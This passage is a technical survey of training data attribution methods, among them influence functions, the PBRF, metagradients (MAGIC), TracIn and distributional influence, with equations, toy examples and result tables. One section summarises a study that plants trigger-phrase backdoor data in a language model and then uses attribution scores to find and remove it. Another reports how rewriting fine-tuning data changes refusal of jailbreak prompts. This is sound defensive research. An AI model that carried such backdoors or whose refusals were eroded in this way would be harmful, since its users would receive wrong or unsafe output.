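Σᵢ D(yᵢ(θ), ŷᵢ) − ℓ(z, θ) + ½ γ‖θ − θ̂‖².

(Bae and colleagues average over the examples, which only rescales γ.)

The first term keeps the outputs on the training data close to what they were. D is the Bregman divergence of the loss, the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds the tangent line drawn at the old one:

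D(y, ŷ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(ŷ) − ∇ℓ(ŷ)·(y − ŷ).

This term is zero when y = ŷ and never negative, provided the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. For squared error it is ½(y − ŷ)². Minimising it amounts to training on the model's own predictions in place of the real labels. The trained parameters therefore already minimise it, so improvement that would have come from further training is not counted as an effect of the removal.

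The second term subtracts the loss on the removed example, which pushes the model to do worse on it. The third is the damping penalty.

To recover the influence function, replace each output by its linear approximation in θ and the divergences by quadratics, and let only the slope of the loss on z remain. The minimum is then at

θ̂ + (G + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

This is the damped influence formula with the Gauss-Newton matrix G in place of the Hessian. G includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters, so it never has negative eigenvalues.

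Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates on MNIST with the changes in test loss from three procedures. These are the rank correlations:

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, chance alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction, so the first column is consistent with no relationship at all. The deletions were random, while Koh and Liang and the fragility study mostly removed top-ranked examples, which helps explain why the correlations with retraining are lower here. The agreement with the PBRF is far beyond chance in four of the five networks. (The ordinary correlation was also high for LeNet, at 0.93.)

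These procedures can give very different results even in a small example. Suppose we train on the ten copies again, now with no regulariser, and stop gradient descent from zero when θ reaches 0.8. If we remove one copy and train from scratch for the same time, θ ends 0.035 lower. Continuing from 0.8 without that copy until training finishes raises θ by 0.2, but so would continuing with all ten. The undamped PBRF gives a fall of 0.022, and the influence function gives a fall of 0.020. Here the PBRF, unlike the finished warm start, at least agrees with the cold start in sign.

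### Further training as the standard

The PBRF is an awkward standard because nobody trains models that way. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) object that its objective is non-standard and tailored to be closer to influence functions, and they propose a more ordinary procedure.

They consider a person who has downloaded a model, along with its training data, but has no access to the training algorithm or to any intermediate state. That person can't go back and find out how much an example contributed to the model. They can only ask how sensitive the finished model is to the example now. Wei and colleagues measure this by further training:

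1. Continue training from the final parameters without the example.
2. Continue in the same way on the full dataset.
3. Subtract the second result from the first, which removes the effect of training for longer.
4. Average over random orders of the data.

In their experiments they subtracted the average over all the single deletions, because subtracting the full-data run left a bias that varied from epoch to epoch.

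They tested eight methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10, and a sentiment classifier built on BERT, leaving out 50 or 100 examples one at a time and averaging over 100 seeds. First-order methods, which compare gradients and ignore curvature, matched further training well at first, but the match worsened as training continued. For methods that estimate the inverse Hessian iteratively, the match stayed steady or improved, but it was never as good as that of the first-order methods at their best.

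First-order methods succeed early because, after one step, the two runs differ only by the missing gradient times the step size, which is exactly what these methods measure. In the example stopped at 0.8, the gap between the runs with and without one copy first grows in proportion to the gradient. It peaks at 0.008 and then shrinks to zero as both runs converge to θ = 1. This model's sensitivity to the copy therefore depends entirely on when we measure it, and Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training to use.

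The similarities were much lower for the image and text models than for the tabular ones. Wei and colleagues concede that one could read their results as showing real agreement only for first-order methods under limited further training, and perhaps none for the last two datasets. They removed only single examples and left groups to later work. A standard that starts from the final model is also poorly suited to the hospital question, because the patients' data has already shaped that model's parameters.

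### Influence as a choice of counterfactual

By this point there were at least four candidates for the correct answer, and a method could look good or bad depending on which one the tester chose. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that "influence" is undefined until someone specifies three things:

- the behaviour to explain, such as the loss on a test example or the score of one answer;
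- the intervention on the data, such as removing an example or raising its weight;
- the counterfactual training process, such as one gradient step, local re-optimisation or retraining from scratch.

Two methods with different specifications can disagree even if both are exact. Li and colleagues call this "specification mismatch" and use "approximation error" only for a wrong answer to a fixed specification.

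They separated the two with a regularised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. This model has a single minimum, which they could find almost exactly, so none of the usual problems with deep networks apply. They changed one part of the specification at a time and compared the rankings of 1,000 training examples using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

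| What changed | Comparison | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Test loss against margin over the strongest wrong class | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Test loss against raw score of one class | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal against a very small increase in weight | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal against a large increase in weight | 0.771 |
| Process | One gradient step against five | 0.957 |
| Process | One gradient step against inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

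The last row is the most striking. A gradient step and local re-optimisation ranked the examples in almost unrelated orders, in a convex model. People often use gradient similarity as a cheap substitute for the influence function, and this result suggests that the two measure different things. (The inverse-Hessian response included damping of 0.01, a hundred times the model's own regularisation, so it was not quite the undamped derivative.)

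With the specification fixed, the inverse-Hessian score agreed well with exact re-optimisation for tiny changes in weight and less well as the changes grew, as expected from the earlier sections. Li and colleagues also write influence as a path integral, and the local formula uses only the slope at the start of the path.

In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the rankings from removal and from finite upweighting were unrelated, with τ between −0.05 and 0.06. The signs agreed for only 5% to 11% of the examples, much less than chance. One possible explanation is that training had not finished. If re-optimising lowers the test loss whether we remove the example or upweight it, both measures mostly reflect that improvement. They then get opposite signs because we treat removal as the reverse of upweighting.

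### Tests on language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the calculation to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from 300 million in earlier work. Its estimates were competitive with those of much slower iterative methods. This is good evidence that the faster method computes the formula accurately, but it doesn't establish how a retrained model would behave, because the comparison was only between two ways of computing influence.

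Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave a mostly negative answer in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two models with about seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. They checked whether the training example with the highest influence on a harmful response was itself harmful. When half the examples were harmful, the influence methods succeeded at least 82% of the time. When 20 of 250 were harmful, the methods succeeded at most 7.3% of the time for Llama 2 and 21.2% for Mistral, compared with 8% for a random choice. A simple comparison of the models' internal representations succeeded at least 96% of the time.

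The influence methods also did badly at matching sentences to training examples with the same emotion or grammatical task, but identified the type of arithmetic problem almost perfectly. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, most fundamentally, the definition of influence itself, because a change in parameters need not change behaviour. But the influence formula converts parameter changes into changes in a chosen behaviour through ∇φ, so this last problem arises if the chosen φ, usually a loss, is a poor measure of the behaviour people care about.

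These tests did not involve removing the selected examples. They relied on the assumption that the most influential examples were those of the same kind, which favours methods based on similarity. The group's 2026 experiments show that the results depend heavily on this assumption. The group fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. Another 500 had the same kind of phrase in a different context, with correct answers. Representation similarity wrongly selected these harmless examples about twice as often as random choice did.

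TracIn, which sums gradient similarities over training, did much better, but only when it measured influence on the right behaviour. Measuring influence on the score of the wrong answer gave an average precision of 0.87, compared with 0.48 for the loss on the whole response and about 0.10 for random ranking. Li and colleagues then removed the top-ranked 10% of examples and retrained. The attack's success rate on triggered questions fell from 81% to 5%, the same as after removing all 500 poisoned examples. Local scores can therefore find a coherent group that matters, even in a fairly large model. However, the scores did not predict how far the success rate would fall, and TracIn uses neither the Hessian nor a single final model.

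Deleting examples by influence score worked much less well in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. The researchers mainly studied whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They ranked the fine-tuning data of four open-weight models, with one to seven billion parameters, by influence on this behaviour. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and either deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote their responses. Each time, they retrained from the same base model with the same data order.

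The influence function makes direct predictions about the first two changes. Deleting supposedly helpful examples should weaken the behaviour, and doubling their weight should strengthen it. But the effects were unstable, no better than those of changing random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting the responses, however, moved the behaviour strongly in whichever direction the researchers chose.

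They repeated the comparison for refusing harmful requests. The unmodified model scored 0.792 on one set of harmful jailbreak prompts, where higher is safer:

| Change | Predicted helpful | Predicted harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

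Deleting examples from either end of the ranking gave the same score. Rewriting examples had large effects, but rewriting random ones to discourage refusal worsened the score on this benchmark almost as much as rewriting those chosen by influence (last row). The influence ranking had a clearer advantage on other benchmarks. On HarmBench, for example, the same change lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.416 when applied to the supposedly helpful examples and to 0.631 when applied to random ones.

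*From Reweighting to Rewriting* points out that rewriting replaces the example's gradient with a different one, so the success of rewriting does not confirm the influence prediction. Only the deletion results show what happens without the data, and they are negative. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since a model probably learns to decline unanswerable questions from many sources, including its pretraining, and 97.5% of the fine-tuning data remained after the deletion. The model had no other source for the behavior that the poisoned examples taught.

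### Failure or a different question

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately describe a nearby model, and that they seemed fragile in neural networks because people compared them with the results of retraining. One strength of this defence is that it identifies what the formula approximates, so researchers can tell whether a better solver improves the estimate. It also removes the effect of extra training, which doesn't belong in an attribution score. And many users don't need the retrained model, because they only want to find mislabelled or suspicious examples.

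One objection to this standard is that it was designed to match influence functions, so it cannot easily show them to be wrong. Users of influence functions had usually wanted to know what the model would have done without the data, and the formula's predictions of that were close to useless in Bae and colleagues' own table. Some of this error is unavoidable, because randomness between training runs can obscure the effect of a single example, whatever the method. But randomness is a weaker explanation for errors on large groups of examples, whose effects should be easier to measure.

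The framework of Li and colleagues helps settle whether a mismatch with retraining counts as an error for the question left open in 2017. It does, even if the formula approximates something else well, because that question specifies both the intervention (removing the hospital's patients) and the process (training without them).

Could the PBRF serve as a global account in its own right? Its definition suggests not. When we remove a group completely, each removed example appears once in the sum of divergences and once in the subtracted losses. The two terms combine to

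D(y, ŷ) − ℓ(y) = −∇ℓ(ŷ)·(y − ŷ) + constant.

The removed example adds no curvature, only a constant push away from its label, as strong as the slope of its loss at the trained model. If the network fits all the hospital's patients perfectly, those slopes are zero and the PBRF leaves the model unchanged, however large the removed group is. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. The PBRF starts from a model trained on the patients, and nothing in its objective removes what the model learned from them.

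The ten copies with training stopped at 0.8 show what happens when the fit is imperfect:

| Change in θ | One removed | Five removed | Ten removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch for the same time | −0.035 | −0.247 | −0.800 |
| PBRF without damping | −0.022 | −0.200 | No minimum |
| Influence function without damping | −0.020 | −0.100 | −0.200 |
| Further training, largest gap between the runs | −0.008 | −0.050 | −0.200 |

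Removing all ten copies leaves only the push, so θ falls without limit. A damping penalty stops the fall, but the resulting change is −2/γ, which is −0.2 for γ = 10 and −2 for γ = 1. The true change is −0.8 and does not depend on γ.

Influence functions are accurate for single examples in many networks when measured against the PBRF, but they describe only models close to the trained one. In deep networks they fail to match the results of retraining even for single examples, so measuring global influence by that standard requires a different method. One candidate is the metagradient, which is computed by differentiating through the actual training run and requires neither a minimum nor an inverse Hessian.

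## Exact derivatives through the training run

Each training update applies a formula to the parameters from the previous one. The chain rule therefore gives the effect of a small change in one example's weight on the final model, even if training has not converged. Researchers call this calculation unrolling.

### Two steps by hand

In gradient descent, step t changes the parameters from θₜ to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ),

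where ηₜ is the learning rate and the sum runs over the batch, the set of examples that the step uses. Let δₜ be the derivative of θₜ with respect to the weight of one example z. The initial parameters don't depend on the weights, so δ₀ = 0. Differentiating the update gives

δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(z, θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's loss at θₜ. The last term is the direct effect of z on this step, and drops out if z is not in the batch. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps. With a small learning rate, it shrinks that effect in directions where the loss curves upwards and enlarges it where the loss curves downwards.

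In this example, the model trains on the ten copies without a regulariser, starting from θ = 0 and taking two steps with a learning rate of η = 0.05. The Hessian is 10, so the factor 1 − ηH is 0.5.

1. At θ = 0, each copy's gradient is −1. Together the copies move θ to 0.5, and δ₁ = 0.05.
2. At θ = 0.5, each copy's gradient is −0.5, and θ moves to 0.75. The effect of the first step shrinks to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The second step adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so δ₂ = 0.05.

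As a direct check, two steps with total weight W end at θ = 1 − (1 − 0.05W)², whose slope at W = 10 is also 0.05. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, credit Satoshi Hara and colleagues with bringing this recursion into data attribution in 2019.

### TracIn and SOURCE

The recursion needs the curvature at every step. TracIn omits the curvature and sums the learning rate times the dot product of the training and test gradients at each saved checkpoint. Applied to both steps of the example, it gives each copy a score of 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. This is more than the true derivative of 0.05 because the sum doesn't account for the second step undoing half of the first step's effect.

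The ten scores add up to 0.75, the total change in θ. More generally, if the steps are small and we use all of them, TracIn divides the change during training among the examples. This describes the run reasonably well, but it doesn't predict what happens when an example is missing. After ten steps, each copy's TracIn score is 0.1, while retraining without one copy lowers θ by only 0.0016.

SOURCE, the method that Bae, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the curvature but simplifies it. It divides the training run into segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each one. Over K steps with a constant gradient g and Hessian H, the recursion has a closed form:

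δ = −[I − (I − ηH)ᴷ] H⁻¹ g.

In a direction with curvature c, this is the influence function multiplied by 1 − (1 − ηc)ᴷ. The factor approaches 1 after many steps if the curvature is high, and stays near zero if the direction is nearly flat. A single long segment at the end of training therefore gives the influence function, and a shorter one has much the same effect as damping. With several segments, the approximation can account for changes in curvature during training.

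### MAGIC

Carrying δ forward requires a separate vector, as large as the model, for every training example. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, instead starts from one chosen behaviour of the final model and works backwards. In one pass back through all the training steps, it computes the metagradient, which is the derivative of that behaviour with respect to the data weights of all the training examples.

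Let sₜ be the state of training at step t. It includes the parameters and any running averages that the optimiser keeps. The calculation goes as follows:

1. At the final state, compute the gradient of the behaviour with respect to that state. Call it Δ_T.
2. Go back one step and reload the state and the batch from before it.
3. Use Δₜ₊₁ to calculate how each example's weight affected the behaviour through this step alone.
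4. Convert Δₜ₊₁ into Δₜ, the sensitivity of the behaviour to the state before the step.
5. Repeat back to the start of training, then add up each example's contributions.

For the two steps above, Δ₂ = 1, so the second step contributes 0.025 per copy. Going back through that step halves the sensitivity, so Δ₁ = 0.5 and the first step contributes 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The total is 0.05, as before.

The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to robots that learn from demonstrations, explains that the simplest solution is to save the model after every step. For a large model, this would take far too much storage. MAGIC uses an earlier algorithm, REPLAY, which keeps only a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of the training. For a run of T steps, REPLAY stores about log T states and takes about T + T log T training steps.

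Computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this took 15 minutes on one GPU. Ilyas and Engstrom found that for a single test image, TRAK and EK-FAC, a widely used approximation to the influence function, were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each test image, while the other two methods take roughly the same time regardless of the number of test images.

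MAGIC also needs training to be smooth in the data weights, so that doubling a small change in weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no additive method can predict their response well. One can often find a similar smooth procedure, though this can take work. For the common optimiser Adam, it involves choosing the small constant under the square root mentioned earlier. In *MathaMAGICal*, a constant of 10⁻⁶ worked, but with 10⁻⁴ the model no longer learned the task.

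Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The metagradient then leaves out whatever the model learned in those steps. If some of the hospital's patients were in those early batches, their scores would omit the effect they had there.

### The error that remains

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC's predictions with the results of retraining, keeping the initial parameters and data order fixed to remove random variation between runs. The derivative is exact apart from small numerical errors, so any mismatch must come from extrapolating it beyond small changes. This test separates the local-global gap from errors in the local estimate more cleanly than any other.

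Ilyas and Engstrom tested three settings: an image classifier (ResNet-9) trained on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikitext, and Gemma-2B fine-tuned to follow instructions. With a random 1% of the data dropped, the LDS was 0.96 for the image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The LDS declined when larger fractions of the data were dropped, which they attribute to the curvature of the response function in the data weights.

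Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured the decline more precisely, using 300 retrained models for each drop fraction. These are the LDS values for exact metagradients:

| Setting | 1% dropped | 5% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| GPT-2-style model fine-tuned on TinyStories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

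The classifier was trained from scratch for 2,000 steps. The language model started from a pretrained checkpoint and was fine-tuned for only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, so it probably moved too little for curvature to matter. For the classifier, curvature matters well before we remove a fifth of the data. If we treat the LDS as an ordinary correlation, the derivative doesn't explain about 17% of the variation between retrained models when we drop 1% of the data, and 39% when we drop 5%.

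None of these tests removed a coherent group. For the ten copies, these are the falls in θ after two and after ten training steps, with the same learning rate as before:

| Copies removed | Actual, 2 steps | Predicted, 2 steps | Actual, 10 steps | Predicted, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.0016 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.055 | 0.0049 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.0098 |

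After two training steps, the exact derivative predicts two thirds of the effect of removing all ten copies, but after ten steps it predicts less than a hundredth. With longer training, the effect of removing all the copies grows, while the slope at the full dataset shrinks towards zero because the other copies have more time to make up for a slightly lower weight on one of them.

Even differentiating through training from scratch can miss the effect of a cold start. In the two-parameter model in the previous section, the influence function missed the effect of removing the first example. The exact derivative is zero too if training runs to convergence, because any positive weight on the example, however small, eventually brings its prediction to 1. The response jumps to 1.5 only when the weight is exactly zero.

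### Many test examples at once

Computing a separate metagradient for each of 1,000 test images would take as much compute as several thousand training runs. Chen and colleagues reduce this compute by combining test examples. The scores form a table with one row per test example and one column per training example. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of the test examples' gradients returns the same weighted sum of the rows. They choose a limited number of these sums and estimate each row by its projection onto them, which takes an extra forward pass through the run for each sum.

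The best sums to measure depend on how the scores will be used. The paper's first method, MAGE, tries to minimize the total squared error across the whole table. The second, SPELL, gives each test example equal importance, as the LDS does. This matters because the lengths of the rows for CIFAR-10 differed by up to 8.6 orders of magnitude, and the longest quarter of the rows accounted for over 99% of the sum of squared lengths. With 500 backward passes for 1,000 images, MAGE had an overall error below 0.5%, but its average error per image was 45%.

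The table gives the LDS for 500 test examples with 1% of the training data dropped:

| Backward passes | CIFAR-10, MAGE | CIFAR-10, SPELL | TinyStories, MAGE | TinyStories, SPELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

With a fifth of the passes, SPELL gets about half of the exact LDS. Random sums do somewhat worse, at 0.36 and 0.45 for 100 passes. A better choice would help only a little. Chen and colleagues computed the full table and found the 100 directions that best fit its rows, weighted equally, and these reached only 0.52 and 0.61. Test examples evidently depend on the training data in too many different ways for a few measurements to summarise.

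### When the model sees an example

The influence function gives two identical training examples the same score, even if one appeared at the start of training and the other at the end. Developers often train large language models on each example only once, so the timing can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues therefore study the effect of removing an example from the step that used it while keeping every other batch unchanged.

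The unrolled estimate for an example used at step t is the product of the learning rate, the example's gradient at that step, and the factors (I − ηH) for all later steps. None of these depends on the test example, so Wang and colleagues compute the product once for each training example and call it the data value embedding. Its dot product with any test gradient gives a score, so new test examples need no further passes through training. For many test examples, this takes much less computation than MAGIC, but it is not exact because the method approximates each Hessian by products of gradients.

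Their formula shows how later data reduces an example's influence. An early text about quantum computing keeps its influence on the final language model if no similar texts follow, but matters less if many do, because the model learns much the same things from them. The later texts substitute for the early one as the ten copies did for each other, but over the course of training.

Wang and colleagues computed average influence scores over a training run of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Influence on the final model was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. They tested this pattern by choosing better batches during only part of the run. Choosing them in the early and late periods, less than half of the run, improved the model about as much as choosing them throughout. Choosing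 them only in the first 4% gave about half of that improvement. These results support the pattern over time, but they don't test the scores of individual examples.

An example's influence can also change sign during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network on animals and plants and their features. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on the dog helped the network with the sparrow in the first stage, because both are animals. In the second stage, when the network had to learn how mammals and birds differ, training on the dog made it worse at the sparrow.

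Lee and colleagues confirmed this by retraining without the dog and comparing the losses throughout training, not only at the end. In another experiment, they removed examples only during short periods, and removal had the largest effect when the example's influence was at its peak. They also estimated influence at saved checkpoints of Pythia language models. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, initially helped the model predict each other, but this soon reversed.

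As Lee and colleagues point out, adding up contributions over training may give a small total for an example that had large but opposite effects at different stages. The total may still be right for the final model, but it doesn't show that the example mattered during training.

### Long training runs

A derivative can be exact and still predict badly, even for a small change to the data, if the response function curves sharply. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found this when they removed single examples from single steps. They first corrected earlier formulas, which assumed plain gradient descent even though most developers train with AdamW, a variant of Adam that rescales each parameter's update. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, this correction raised the rank correlation between predictions and retraining results from 0.48 to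 0.84.

They traced most of the remaining error, at least in a small MNIST network, to the first-order approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining training steps. In that network, the corrected formula had a correlation of 0.79 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but only 0.21 at 10⁻³. Wang and colleagues prove that the error of unrolling stays bounded however long the run is, but their theorem requires smaller learning rates for longer runs.

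*MathaMAGICal* tested MAGIC on language models as they acquired a skill. It trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on data that was half web text and half arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal procedures, and code. The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. The 200 test problems were all of this missing kind.

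Differentiating through the smaller model's full training run failed. The running sensitivity Δ grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step backwards, which over 30,518 steps would multiply it by at least 10⁵², far beyond the range of a standard 32-bit number. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Clipping Δ at each step made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, which is close to chance given that each test used 12 subsets.

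The researchers then started from saved checkpoints and differentiated through 100 further steps. For the larger model, they removed a random 1% of the data from each of these windows and retrained 48 times:

| Window | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
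| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

The scores were least accurate as the skill first appeared, but they were still good. Dot products of gradients at the starting checkpoint had an LDS near zero in most of the windows tested, so following even 100 steps of training makes a large difference.

The derivatives predicted poorly over longer windows. In the smaller model, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for comparable windows of 100 steps, but 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Smaller batches also gave worse results, and the experiments did not fully separate the effect of batch size from that of window length. The number of steps can't fully explain the decline, because exact metagradients worked well over 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10. The drop fraction was 1% throughout, so how far a derivative remains useful depends on the training run as well as on how much data we remove.

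*MathaMAGICal* also points out that a score is a sum over the steps of a window, so it is defined only for that window. A score for the 100 steps in which a skill appears measures the effect of the data in those steps, given what the model had already learned. Scores from several windows don't add up to the effect on the final model, because each score is based on the loss at the end of its own window.

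The same experiments included a test close to the hospital question. Starting from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared, the researchers removed one whole format, 12.5% of the data, and trained for eight epochs. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with an average of 148 after removing the same amount of data at random. Without the isolated facts it solved 126, and removing either of the other two formats left it solving about 140.

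Adding up the scores of individual worked examples gave little sign of this. Many were strongly helpful and many strongly harmful, so the format's average was close to zero and changed sign between windows. Ranking the four formats by how extreme their scores were in both directions gave the same order as ranking them by how much damage their removal did. The two rankings would match by chance once in 24 times, and the worked examples had the advantage of sharing the test's format. Still, the spread of the scores appears to be a better indicator of a format's importance here than their sum, which an additive prediction uses.

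The rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to other runs. When the researchers kept the same blocks but changed the batch size, the optimiser or the damping, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was at most 0.09. Changing the random seed gave correlations between 0 and 0.08. Worked examples and isolated facts were still overrepresented among the extreme scores across runs. An exact derivative can therefore be accurate for one run but almost useless for predicting the same block's effect in another.

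## Influence on the distribution of models that training could produce

Influence scores from one training run may not hold for another, so some researchers study how the data changes the distribution of models that training could produce.

### Why one retraining is not enough

If we retrain a model once without an example and compare it with the original, the difference combines the example's effect with random variation between the two training runs. Suppose a behaviour varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and removing the example shifts its average by σ/10. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ, fourteen times the effect. With R runs in each condition, the standard error of the estimated shift is σ√(2/R), so reducing it to half the size of the shift takes 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic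 Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) describes how Elisa Nguyen and colleagues responded to this problem in 2023 by treating an attribution score as a random variable.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that leave-one-out tests on neural networks work but are noisy. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients, and predicted the effect of removing single examples by differentiating through training (unrolling). The correlation between predictions and retraining results was close to zero for single runs but approached 90% for averages over hundreds of seeds, even though the original and retrained models used different seeds. Noise could therefore explain some of the poor leave-one-out results in earlier studies. However, these predictions came from unrolling,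 so they do not show that the influence formula would have done as well.

### Comparing two distributions

With a random seed, the response function no longer gives a single number for each set of data weights. It gives a distribution. Let X be the measured behaviour after training on all the data, and Y the behaviour after training without some example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define distributional influence as any measure of the difference between the distributions of X and Y, and they consider three:

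- mean influence, E[X] − E[Y];
- variance influence, Var(Y) − Var(X);
- Wasserstein influence, which takes any change in the distribution into account.

To estimate the Wasserstein influence from equal numbers of runs with and without an example, we sort each set of outcomes, pair them in order, and take the root mean square of the gaps. For normal distributions, the squared influence is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If removing an example shifts the mean by 0.1 and doubles the standard deviation from 1 to 2, the influence is 1.005, almost all of it due to the wider spread.

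In a one-dimensional regression, the example with the most Wasserstein influence was not the one with the most mean influence. Removing the example with the most Wasserstein influence shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. On MNIST, removals of some examples were predicted to reduce the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

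They then compared how groups of training data ranked by mean, variance and Wasserstein influence. For each of two small networks, they removed 20 random groups, each 10% of the data, and retrained 50 times without each group. On average, the mean and Wasserstein rankings shared about half of their top tenth. The mean and variance rankings shared only 8% for the concrete network and 11% for the MNIST network, where 10% would be expected by chance. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since 50 runs determine a variance only to within about 20%. But unrolling, unlike the other methods tested, could predict the changes in variance, so they were not all noise. The LDS would miss these changes because it averages over seeds, which leaves only the mean influence.

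### What influence functions compute after long training

Unrolling tracks δ, the derivative of the parameters with respect to an example's weight, through training. At a minimum of the loss, δ stops changing in the curved directions once Hδ = −∇ℓ, the equation that the influence function solves. In flat directions the Hessian H is zero, so δ keeps the value it accumulated in earlier steps.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. In almost every run that converges to a local minimum, δ approaches

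−H⁺ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) + a part in the flat directions.

H⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero curvatures and ignores the zero ones. The theorem doesn't require convexity or a single minimum. Its main conditions are that:

- the learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough for training to keep moving;
- at the minima, the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions;
- the nonzero curvatures at the minima stay above some positive value;
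- gradient descent converges quickly enough near the minima.

In the concrete experiment, the correlation between unrolling and influence functions reached about 90% late in training. The part in the flat directions hardly affected the network's output.

This suggests a way to predict the distribution for reweighted data without retraining. We train many models on the original data, apply the influence formula to each, and treat the shifted models as a sample of what retraining would produce. A second theorem supports this approach under a different assumption, that training draws the parameters from a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters with lower loss are more probable. In the limit where all the probability is on the global minima, no other small shift of each model matches the distribution for the reweighted data better. However, this theorem assumes that the reweighted example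 has the same loss at every global minimum. Otherwise, changing its weight would move probability from some minima to others, which small shifts of each model cannot do.

Both theorems concern infinitesimal changes in weight, so the influence function remains a local measure.

### The Bayesian influence function

Bayesian statistics gives a distribution over models without any random seeds. If each loss is a negative log-likelihood and p₀ is the prior, the posterior distribution for data weights w is

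p(θ | w) ∝ p₀(θ) exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)).

The average behaviour E[φ] is the integral of φ times the right-hand side, divided by Z, the integral of the right-hand side alone. Differentiating with respect to wᵢ brings down a factor of −ℓᵢ in each integral. The derivative of the numerator is −Z·E[φℓᵢ] and that of Z is −Z·E[ℓᵢ], so the quotient rule gives

∂E[φ]/∂wᵢ = −E[φℓᵢ] + E[φ]E[ℓᵢ] = −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ).

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Bayesian influence function. If the models that fit example i well also tend to have a high φ, giving the example more weight raises the average φ. The formula doesn't require a Hessian or a converged model.

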